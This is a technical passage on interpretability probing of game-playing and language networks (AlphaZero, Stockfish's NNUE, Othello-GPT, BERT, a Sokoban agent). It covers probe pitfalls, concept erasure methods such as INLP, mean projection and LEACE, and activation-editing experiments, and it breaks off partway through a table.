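The penalty grows at the rate λ as the weight moves away from zero. If λ is larger than the rate at which the prediction error initially falls, the best value for the weight is exactly zero. With λ = 0.01 and an activation of 5, this happens whenever f is below about 0.7%.

In a balanced dataset, half the positions contain a queen that can be captured. That is an average of about 0.8% for each of the 64 squares, so the probe would ignore any square slightly rarer than average. With the study's larger penalty of 0.1, a square would need a share of nearly 7%, and the probe would ignore most or all of the board. More training positions would not help, because f is a share and would stay the same.

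The actual probe for queen captures was accurate, so AlphaZero evidently does not store them in quite this way. It may use larger activations or gather the information into fewer places. The example is more relevant to concepts whose probes scored badly, such as those involving pawns.

One remedy is to add up each channel over the board before fitting the probe. The queen-capture channel then becomes a single number that is positive in half of the training positions, and the probe needs only one weight to read it. The sum no longer shows where the queen is, so it suits a probe for whether the queen can be captured, but not one for which square is under attack. Another remedy is to use the same weights on every square, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban, which pools the examples from common and rare squares.

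### Compression

A network with few activations has to pack many facts into each one, and this too can hide a concept from a linear probe. Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no facts, A and B, in a single number:

| A | B | Number stored |
|---|---|---:|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 2 |
| yes | yes | 3 |

Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no concepts, A and B, in a single number: 0 if neither is true, 1 if only B is true, 2 if only A is true, and 3 if both are true. The number preserves both concepts, and a linear probe can read A by checking whether the number is above 1.5. But B is true at 1 and 3 and false at 0 and 2, so no single cut-off separates the two groups. If the four cases are equally common, the best linear probe gets B right only 75% of the time.

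Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether this happens with chess positions. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The input was a list of 768 zeros and ones, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. The next three layers had 1,024, 64 and 32 numbers, and the second half of the network expanded the 32 numbers back to 768.

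At each stage of training, the researchers fitted probes to the 32-number code and to the reconstruction. They looked for two simple concepts: whether White has a queen and whether a white queen stands on its starting square. The network computes the reconstruction from the code alone, so the code must contain any information that appears in the reconstruction.

The linear probe's accuracy on the code rose and then fell for both concepts. Over the same period, its accuracy on the reconstruction either kept rising or stayed at 100%. The network was preserving information about the queen, but anyone who looked only at the linear probe on the code would have concluded that the network was losing it. A probe with two hidden layers, of 100 and 10 units, measured this more accurately.

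The finished autoencoder reconstructed its input with an accuracy of 0.9973, but a network that output only zeros would get at least 95.8% of the 768 values right, because a chess position has at most 32 pieces. If the figure counts individual values, about two per position are wrong, as they would be if one piece were misplaced. The argument about the queen does not depend on this accuracy, because the probes on the reconstruction show directly that the information about the queen survived.

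Pálsson and Björnsson call their experiment somewhat contrived. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, whereas a game network has to make useful facts easy for its later layers to use. The autoencoder also compresses 768 numbers into 32, while each AlphaZero layer has more than twice as many activations as the network has inputs. The result is therefore more of a concern for small networks, such as the one inside Stockfish that the researchers went on to study.

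### The dispute over flexible probes

Nonlinear probes succeeded where linear ones failed in both Othello-GPT and the autoencoder, but they are not always the better choice, because a flexible probe can compute part of the concept itself. If a layer held only a clear record of the moves, a powerful enough probe could replay the game and report the board perfectly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board in the original Othello result.

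McGrath and colleagues chose linear probes for AlphaZero because they wanted the probe to reflect structure in the network's activations, not learn complicated relationships of its own. A linear probe can't detect many combinations of facts, such as the rook's attack on the king, unless the network has already computed them.

Using only linear probes assumes that networks store concepts linearly. A network doesn't have to, because its next layers are nonlinear and can use information that a linear probe cannot read. Pálsson and Björnsson recommend more complex probes for chess, partly because of an experiment in which they retrained Stockfish's network without certain concepts.

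In Othello, two pieces of evidence made the first explanation, that the probe had computed the board, unlikely even before anyone found the right labels. The nonlinear probe did badly on an untrained network, so its flexibility alone was not enough. It also had only one hidden layer, which gives it little capacity to replay a game in which a disc may flip many times. But an untrained network may pass on the moves in a more garbled form than a trained one, so the comparison could not fully rule out the first explanation. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" ruled it out, because a weighted sum of a move list cannot work out a long series of flips.

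The nonlinear probe's success suggested that the activations contained the board, and the large gap between its accuracy and the linear probe's suggested that either the labels or the assumption of linearity was wrong. A researcher who finds such a gap can look for a definition of the concept that closes it. If none turns up, the network may store the concept nonlinearly or the probe may be computing it, and a nonlinear probe's score doesn't show which.

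Flexible probes also need more data. Pálsson and Björnsson used a million chess positions so that every type of probe they tested would have enough. With only a few hundred labelled positions, a nonlinear probe can easily score lower than a linear one, as happened with the strategic themes in the chess transformer.

### Minimum description length

Minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, penalizes a probe's flexibility. McGrath and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement on their method, and Garg lists Voita and Titov's work among the ways to control a probe's capacity.

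The idea is to measure how briefly one person could send a set of labels to another. Suppose both have the activations for 1,000 positions, but only the sender knows which positions contain a fork. If half of them do, sending the answers directly takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits. A probe can shorten the message, because an answer that the probe already expects costs little to send. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs

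−log₂ p bits

This is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. The receiver also needs the probe, though, and a probe with many finely tuned weights takes a long message to describe. The total cost is therefore

description of the probe + labels given the probe

With a flexible probe, the labels may take fewer bits to send, but the probe's weights may take more bits to describe. If the probe succeeds only by memorising the labels, describing its weights will take about as many bits as sending the labels directly.

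One version avoids describing the probe's weights. The sender transmits the first block of labels at one bit each. The sender and receiver then fit the same probe to that block in the same way, and use it to encode and decode the next block. They refit the probe to all the labels sent so far and repeat until every label is sent. A probe that needs many examples requires a longer message because it predicts the early blocks badly.

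In the following invented example, two probes predict the last 600 labels equally well:

| Labels sent | Linear probe, bits per label | Flexible probe, bits per label |
|---|---:|---:|
| first 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| next 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| next 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| last 600 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total bits** | **230** | **370** |

After fitting, both probes would score about the same on an ordinary accuracy test. The difference of 140 bits shows that the linear probe reached that accuracy from far fewer examples. If the concept were stored nonlinearly, the linear probe would stay near one bit per label, and the flexible probe would need fewer bits in total despite its slow start. The researcher does not have to decide in advance which type of probe to trust.

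The method could also have helped with Othello. A flexible probe can learn both "black" and "mine", but "mine" should need fewer examples and so give a shorter message. The researcher would still have had to think of "mine" before comparing the two. Message lengths depend on the number of positions and on which probes the researcher tries. They are useful for comparing layers or labels on the same data, but there is no fixed length at which a network counts as having a concept.

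### Concepts that nobody has labelled

A supervised probe, however flexible, can't find a concept that has no labels. To look for unlabeled concepts, researchers first find patterns in the activations and then try to work out what each one means. *From States to Dynamics* uses both approaches on Othello-GPT, with linear probes for chosen classes and an unsupervised method for features that nobody specified.

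One unsupervised method is non-negative matrix factorisation, which McGrath and colleagues applied to AlphaZero. It approximates a large table of activations, Z, as the product of two smaller ones:

Z ≈ U F

Each row of F is a recurring pattern of activations, and U records how strongly each pattern appears in each place. The entries in U and F cannot be negative, so patterns cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The method suits AlphaZero, whose activations are never negative.

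According to Pálsson and Björnsson, Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts beyond human chess knowledge and taught them to top grandmasters. A list of labels could not have included such a concept, because no player had a name for it.

The newest work breaks a chess transformer's activations into sparse features. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a Leela Chess Zero network that plays at grandmaster level without search. One of their tools, a transcoder, learns to imitate part of a layer in two steps:

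z = Top-K(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂z + b₂

The first step computes many weighted sums of the input x, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step approximates the layer's real output from the few that remain. Each weighted sum resembles a linear probe, but its weights are fitted to reproduce the layer's output, without using chess labels. The researchers trained their tools on 800 million squares from online games.

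Three chess players, rated from above 1000 to above 2100, then scored each feature from 1 to 5 for how consistent its activating situations were. There were only three raters, but the gap was large, with transcoder features averaging 4.15 and the network's individual neurons 2.05.

Lin and colleagues also wrote a rule for each of several selected features and compared each feature with its rule using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of the rule's cases in which the feature is active.

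| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The queens can be exchanged | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| The opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The researchers attribute the low recall of some features to "feature splitting", in which several features each cover part of a concept. If so, the feature for checkmate threats would respond to only some kinds of threat, and other features would cover the rest. The proposed meaning could also be too broad. A supervised probe for checkmate threats would combine all the relevant features automatically, which is an advantage of starting with labels.

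*Chessformer* applies a similar tool to Maia-3, with 8,192 features. The features are in arbitrary order, so the paper shows the first 20 from each layer to avoid cherry-picking. Some features looked meaningless when the researchers saw only the positions that activated them most strongly, but became clear once they could see which squares were responsible. The paper describes these results as preliminary. A person still has to guess what each feature means, and testing the guess requires a rule and labelled positions, as an ordinary probe does.

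## Why a high score does not show that a concept matters to play

A linear probe can score well on a concept that has no effect on the network's play. This happens either because the probe detects a confounder, another property that tends to occur with the concept, or because it detects the concept from information that no later part of the network uses.

These errors need different tests. To expose a confounder, a researcher needs positions where its usual correlation with the concept does not hold. For the bishop pair, these include endgames in which one side still has both bishops. If the probe fails there, it was probably relying on the number of pieces. Such tests cannot detect information that the network encodes but does not use, because the probe really does predict the concept. To detect unused information, the researcher has to change the network's training or activations and see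 whether its play changes.

### Concepts that cannot vary alone

Some chess concepts are so entangled that no position separates them cleanly. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Suppose White's king is on e1, White's queen on e4 and Black's rook on e8, with nothing else on the file. The rook can capture the queen. Testing whether a network responds to that fact alone would require the same position with the queen safe. But moving the queen off the file puts the king in check. Removing the rook changes the material, and placing a pawn between rook and queen changes the pawn structure and the mobility of several pieces. McGrath and colleagues say it is philosophically tricky to ask whether a network "really" computes a concept.

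The problem is less severe across many positions than within one. Queens are often under attack without being pinned, so a researcher can balance the data to make check equally common whether or not the queen can be captured. Detecting check then does not improve a probe's score. This works for a few known confounders, but ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, many rare or impossible. Researchers also cannot balance a confounder they have not thought of.

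### What the first Stockfish probes seemed to show

Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network called NNUE, which made it about 80 Elo points stronger than it was with its hand-written evaluation. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) fitted linear probes to this network's input and first hidden layer, using 100,000 positions. Their concepts were the terms of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. Every concept scored higher on the hidden layer than on the input, and they took this to mean that the network was learning to represent the concepts.

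They also estimated each concept's importance by its Shapley value in a linear model that predicts the network's evaluation from the concepts. This value is the average increase in the model's r² when the concept is added, across all combinations of the other concepts. Material had the highest value, 0.412. "Winnable", a term that reduces the score in endgames that are hard to win, came second at 0.187, while "space" had only 0.002. Probe scores seemed to follow importance, since the score for "winnable" was more than four times higher after the first layer than on the input, while the score for "space" hardly rose.

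However, both measures rely on correlation, so the probe and the linear model will both give "winnable" a high score if the network computes something that merely resembles it. Both measures can also miss a concept that the network uses, as king safety shows. Its Shapley value was only 0.019 for the network, against 0.086 for the hand-written evaluation, and probes predicted it poorly. Yet when Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the two evaluations disagreed, they found that the network evaluated attacks on the king more realistically. They concluded that it had learned a better way to evaluate king safety than the one their labels described.

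### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

A year later, the same researchers, Pálsson and Björnsson, tested directly whether probe accuracy indicates importance. They trained Stockfish 15.1's network once on the full dataset, then trained further versions, each without the positions that contained one particular concept. The training program discarded each such position and drew another, so every version received batches of the same size. Removing a concept excluded at most just under 14% of the dataset.

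Each version then played 9,000 games against the network trained on everything, 3,000 at each of three search depths (14, 15 and 16 half-moves). If a version scores a share s of the points, its loss in Elo is

Elo loss = 400 × log₁₀((1 − s) / s)

A score of 45.5%, for example, corresponds to a loss of about 31 points. The researchers used this loss as the concept's importance.

| Positions removed from training | Score against the full network | Elo loss |
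|---|---:|---:|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept in the order is an irrelevant one that Pálsson and Björnsson invented, and its loss is indistinguishable from zero. The rest of the order mostly matches the advice in chess books, where the bishop pair is worth much more than a pair of knights.

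Probes on the full network were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, so a researcher who had only the probe scores would have ranked the two concepts as equals. The losses, however, were 21.7 and 10.0 points. That gap of 11.7 is unlikely to be chance in the games, because the margins on the two figures combine to √(3.6² + 3.8²) = 5.2.

The researchers also checked how retraining changed the value each network assigned to the pieces. The network retrained without positions in which only one side had a queen valued a queen about half a pawn lower. The one retrained without the bishop-pair positions undervalued the second bishop, and the one without the knight-pair positions overvalued the second knight. The knight result helps to explain why removing examples of a concept that confers little advantage can still lower a network's rating by 10 Elo points, since a network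 needs examples of two knights to learn that the pair has no special value.

Across the six concepts, the correlation between a probe's accuracy and the Elo loss rose when the researchers subtracted the probe's accuracy on the network retrained without the concept. The correlation was highest for a probe with two hidden layers.

| Score compared with Elo loss | Linear probe | Decision trees | Neural probe |
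|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on the full network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| The same, minus accuracy on the retrained network | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The subtraction also improved predictions of each concept's importance based on the other five concepts. The average error fell from 9.61 to 5.68 Elo points for the linear probe and from 8.84 to 3.68 for the neural probe. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network had brought no such improvement.

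### How much six concepts can show

The linear probe's correlation of 0.69 is much less certain than it looks. A standard way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.69 / 0.31) = 0.85

On this scale the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), which for six concepts is 1/√3 = 0.58. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.58, or −0.28 to 1.98, which converts back to a correlation between about −0.3 and 0.96. The probe might therefore predict importance almost perfectly or not at all. The same calculation gives 0.43 to 0.99 for the neural probe's 0.92, so that correlation is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The calculation also assumes that the concepts are a random sample, but the researchers picked them by hand and included an obviously vital one and a meaningless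 one. Those two had the highest and lowest probe accuracy, and they may account for much of the correlation.

The subtracted scores should also track the Elo loss well because both measures compare the same two networks. If removing a concept's positions happens to disrupt training badly, the retrained network will tend to play worse and represent the concept less clearly, which raises both numbers. A researcher who has already retrained the network can also measure the Elo loss directly by playing the games, without using a probe to estimate it.

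The Elo loss is an imperfect measure of importance. It can be too high because positions in which only one side has a queen include queen against rook, queen against a pawn about to promote, and many other endgames, and a network that never trains on them misses everything else it could have learned from them. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they may have removed valuable related concepts. The loss can also be too low, because a network can learn part of a concept from other positions. The network trained without queen advantages still valued a queen roughly correctly, so its loss of 31.6 points reflects an error of half a pawn, not what would happen if the full network could no longer account for queens. Search may also hide some mistakes, since an engine searching 14 half-moves ahead can often find that a queen is winning. The experiment most directly measures how much a network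 gains from training on certain positions, which is related to whether the finished network uses the concept but is not the same thing.

The error margins in the table account for chance in the games but not in the training. The study reports one network for each concept, and two networks trained on identical data might differ by a few Elo points. The researchers also probed only the second layer. After that layer, the network sends each position down one of eight paths depending on the number of pieces, which makes it hard to fit a single probe. A probe on a deeper layer might have separated the bishop pair from the knight pair.

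These problems affect the comparison between those two concepts least, because it does not rely on a correlation. One clear counterexample is enough to show that concepts with equal probe accuracy can differ in how much they matter to play.

### Decodable without being needed

When Pálsson and Björnsson removed queen or bishop-pair positions from the network's training data, the probe's accuracy for that concept fell noticeably, but when they did the same for the four less important concepts, accuracy stayed about the same. For example, a probe could detect a knight-pair advantage nearly as well in a network that had never trained on a position with one.

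Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, had found the same thing in language networks. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version on only the 69,652 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer. They trained a comparison version on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both for tense, using sentences in the past and the present. In one architecture, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the past-tense version and 82.9% accurate on the comparison version. Results were similar when they probed for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

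Most of this information came from the word vectors the networks started training with, which already encoded much about tense. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still almost equal for the two networks and above the 50% expected from guessing.

They also designed a task in which the irrelevant property was pure noise. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. It did worse on networks with fewer activations, which suggests that a small network is more likely to drop information it doesn't need.

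Training pushes a network toward correct outputs but does little to remove harmless information. AlphaZero, with its large layers and residual blocks, is therefore likely to contain information it does not use. Stockfish's much smaller network has less room for it. Ravichander and colleagues used probes with a hidden layer, so their exact figures do not apply to linear probes, but the basic argument does.

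Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. This is true only if the probe could have found the concept had it been there. The failure of linear probes to find "black" and "white" in Othello shows how easily a probe can miss a concept that is present.

### Amnesic probing

Retraining a network for every concept is expensive. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed erasing a property from the activations of a finished network and measuring how much worse it then does its job. Their method starts from an ordinary linear probe with weights w and changes each list of activations h to

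h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

This removes the part of h that lies along w, so the probe gives every input the same score. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common answer.

Erasing anything might do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If this does as much harm as removing the property, there is no evidence that the network used the property. They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

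| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
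| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected where phrases began and ended much more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time. But removing this information did not hurt word prediction and seemed to help slightly. Probe accuracy was lowest for grammatical relations, yet removing them hurt word prediction the most. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to word prediction was only 0.09 (p = 0.87).

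This near-zero correlation is based on only six properties, so it is as imprecise as the 0.69 for Stockfish. The drops are also hard to compare, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions for one property and 22 for another, so Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties. The phrase boundaries are stronger evidence, because the probe found them and removing them did not change performance. Even here, earlier layers may have used the information before it reached the last one. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance does not prove that information is unused, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same output in another way.

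### When the eraser removes the wrong thing

Amnesic probing uses a probe to find the information to remove, so a confounded probe leads it to remove the wrong information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that this can happen even when the concept is perfectly readable and the confounder adds nothing to the probe's accuracy.

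An invented example shows how. Suppose a layer has two activations. A is positive whenever a concept is present and negative whenever it is absent. B is what the network uses to choose its move, and the network ignores A completely. The data contain four kinds of position, all equally common:

| Concept | A | B | B after removing the probe's direction | B after removing the difference in means |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
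| present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| present | 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| absent | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| absent | −3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A probe could classify every position using A alone, but the nearest positions would then be only 1 unit from its boundary. If it weights A and B equally, all four are 1.41 units away. Logistic regression trained long enough without a penalty converges to the boundary that maximizes the distance to the nearest positions, so the probe will use B as well. Removing the probe's direction then sets B to zero in two of the four positions, so the network can no longer choose a move there. A researcher using amnesic probing would conclude that the network had been using the concept.

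Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with networks they had trained to ignore a concept, using only examples in which it never varied. Erasing the concept should have had no effect on these networks. On an artificial task, erasure eventually reduced their accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. On a sentence-comparison task where the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never", accuracy also fell to the level of guessing whenever the concept and the correct answer were correlated in the data used for the erasure. Stopping the erasure early could be worse. In one case, a network with the concept partly erased had begun to depend on it, and adding or removing the concept in the input shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

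Removing random directions for comparison does not protect against this error. Removing a direction that mixes the concept with something the network needs will usually do more damage than removing a random one, so the direction will pass the test. Elazar and colleagues also ran a more useful control, in which they gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its final stage. This should restore performance if the erasure removed only the property. It did for most properties, but for grammatical relations accuracy recovered to only 73.8%.

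### Gentler erasers

Later work traced much of the damage to the number of directions removed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases, so the original test no longer supported the claim that BERT used those properties.

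For each class, mean projection takes the average activations, subtracts the average for all the other classes, and removes the resulting direction, without fitting a probe. For grammatical relations, it removed 41 directions instead of 779. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. So BERT seems to rely on something that goes with grammatical relations, but removing it lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points, not the 87 that Elazar and colleagues measured. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to 96.8%, compared with 87.1% after INLP.

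The last column of the invented example shows why this can work better. The average activations are (2, 0) with the concept and (−2, 0) without it. Their difference lies entirely along A, so removing that direction leaves B and the network's moves unchanged.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing all linear information about a concept with the smallest possible change to the activations. When the labels are available, it is

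X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

where X is the activations, Z the label, E[Z] its average, Σ_XZ the covariance between activations and label, and Σ_ZZ⁺ the (pseudo)inverse of the label's own covariance. For a yes-or-no concept, this simply shifts the two groups of positions until their averages coincide. With LEACE, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found an even smaller drop for grammatical relations, to 86.8%.

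Neither method solves the problem of confounders. If nine in ten of the "present" positions in the example were of the first kind, and nine in ten of the "absent" positions were of the third, the averages would be (1.2, 0.8) and (−1.2, −0.8). B would then predict the concept, so any method that removes all linear information about the concept would have to change B too. In chess, erasing information about the bishop pair would also erase some information about how many pieces remain, and losing either could reduce playing strength. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing such methods on networks trained to ignore a property, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not do.

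These methods can also remove too little. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear predictor may still recover a concept after an eraser has removed all linear information about it. The later layers of a game network might also recover it.

### Measuring what the moves favour

Another option is to leave the activations alone and look at the moves, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* does for each layer of its Leela network. A layer's preference for a concept is the change that its favoured moves would be expected to make to Stockfish's score:

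preference = Σₐ p(a) × [c(position after a) − c(position now)]

Here p(a) is the probability of move a, and c is the concept's score. If a layer gives a probability of 0.75 to a move that raises king safety by 0.4 and 0.25 to one that lowers it by 0.2, its preference for king safety is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25.

This comes closer to testing what matters to play, because a concept that the network represents but never uses to choose moves should show no consistent preference. Confounders remain a problem, though. Castling improves king safety and also brings a rook towards the centre. The network would show the same preference whichever of these led it to castle.

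## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

Erasing a concept tests only whether play gets worse, and many kinds of damage can make play worse. Changing a concept to a different value allows a more specific prediction. If a network chooses its moves partly by reading a feature that a probe has found, editing that feature should produce moves that suit the edited position. For a linear probe, the edit is a single addition:

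z′ = z + αw

Here z is the list of activations, w the probe's weight vector, and α the strength of the edit. A positive α adds the concept and a negative one removes it. For example, the invented bishop-pair probe with weights (2, −1) and a bias of −3 gave a position with activations (1, 2) a score of −3. With α = 1.2, the edit changes the activations to (3.4, 0.8) and raises the score to 3.

Adding αw to the activations z always raises the probe's own score by α‖w‖², so the higher score is not evidence that the network uses what the probe finds. The evidence comes from the edit's effect on the later layers, which process the edited activations as usual. If one of these layers computes a weighted sum u · z, the edit changes that sum by α(u · w). This change is large if w points in nearly the same direction as u, and zero if the two are at right angles.

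Any big enough change to the activations might alter a move, so the usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. In a layer with d activations, a random vector typically changes u · z by about 1/√d times as much as a vector of the same length along u. That is about 4% for Othello-GPT's 512 activations, but 18% for the Sokoban agent's 32 activations for one square.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

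Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind in 2022, using their nonlinear probe. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe reported the board they wanted:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the vector for the latest move, p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the board with one square changed, and L is the cross-entropy loss. They took several such steps in every layer from the fourth to the eighth.

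Suppose an empty square, an opponent's disc and one of the player's own discs are side by side in a row, in that order. Playing on the empty square is legal because it traps the opponent's disc. If an edit turns the middle disc into the player's own, the move traps nothing along that row and becomes illegal unless it traps something in another direction. The researchers compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. For a board with ten legal moves, they took the network's ten highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

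Over 1,000 test cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore cannot have succeeded by recalling similar boards from its training games.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* replaced this procedure with vector addition. The change is smaller than it looks, because the gradient for a linear probe is itself a sum of the probe's weight vectors:

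∂L/∂x = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)wₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the probe gives to state k, and yₖ is 1 for the desired state and 0 for the others. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that "mine" and "yours" were the right labels, then simply added the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Gradient edit | Vector addition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
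| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Each wrong move in the network's list counts as two errors because it takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.10 over 1,000 cases therefore means that at least 95% of the flips produced a perfect list, and 0.02 means at least 99% of the erasures did. The baseline is making no edit rather than editing with a random vector, but a random vector is very unlikely to produce the exact list of legal moves for a different board.

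The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and linear probes detected these with an F1 score of up to 0.97. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" vector for one such disc, errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so this information affects the predictions.

Edits can also show which squares matter for a particular move. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random legal games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

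Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared the first layer where their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where the network's output stage, applied early, gave the correct legal moves. If the network always worked out legal moves from the board, the board should come first. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the moves often came first, and this became more common as the game went on. The moves still often came first when the researchers required the probes to read only 90% of the squares correctly, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

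Late in the game, few squares are empty and a growing share of them are legal moves, so the network may do well with a simpler rule that combines "empty" with a clue such as "surrounded by the opponent's discs". But the board representation still affects its predictions. On 1,000 positions after move 30, editing it reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and later corrects it using the board representation.

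### Editing a chess model trained on game records

Karvonen tested whether such edits also work in a network trained on human games. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy in the larger of two chess models, compared with 74.7% in an untrained copy. For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" without changing the written game the model received as input. If the edit worked, the model's next moves would be legal on a board without that pawn.

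The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on the modified board from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low without the edit mostly because the model repeatedly output moves for the missing piece. The edit was not perfectly precise. In one example, the probes no longer detected a pawn on c2, but their confidence about the other pawns also fell.

The effect of an edit depends heavily on the layer. In the smaller, eight-layer model, editing only the fifth layer gave 85.5% legal moves, close to the 90.4% from editing several layers. Editing only the first layer lowered the share to 7.7%, from 41.0% with no edit.

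Karvonen also edited the model's estimate of the players' skill. Predicting a human's next move requires some idea of their skill, and the probe for telling weak players from strong ones was 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% on an untrained model. Adding a "skill" vector raised the larger model's score against a weak setting of Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, and from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of the random-start games as low-skill, so the model may have been imitating weak players before the edit.

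Karvonen obtained the vector behind those skill results without using the probe, by averaging the activations in games between strong players and subtracting the average for weak ones. The best vector derived from the probe did almost as well in the larger model, with 42.2%, but less well in the smaller one, with 24.7% against 31.3% for the averaged vector. Reversing the edit lowers the score in normal games, but that is weaker evidence than an improvement, since many kinds of damage would make a model play worse and few would make it play better.

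### From probe to plan to steering in Sokoban

The most complete study of this kind is by Bush and colleagues, who asked whether their Sokoban agent plans. The agent has no separate model of the game for simulating moves. They count the agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

The first step used the probes that predict, for each square, the direction of the agent's next arrival and of the next box push. These did far better than probes given the raw puzzle. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some puzzles, the agent's activations first showed a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that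 worked.

If the arrows are a plan, extra computation should improve them. The agent performs three rounds of computation before each action. The researchers made it stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 extra rounds, and the probes' macro F1 rose over those rounds. The probes are scored against what the agent goes on to do, so a higher score means that the decoded plan matches the agent's later behaviour more closely, not necessarily that the plan is better.

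Finally, the researchers tried to steer the agent with the probe's vectors. They designed 25 puzzles with a short and a long route for the agent and 25 with the same choice for a box, then made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

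| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
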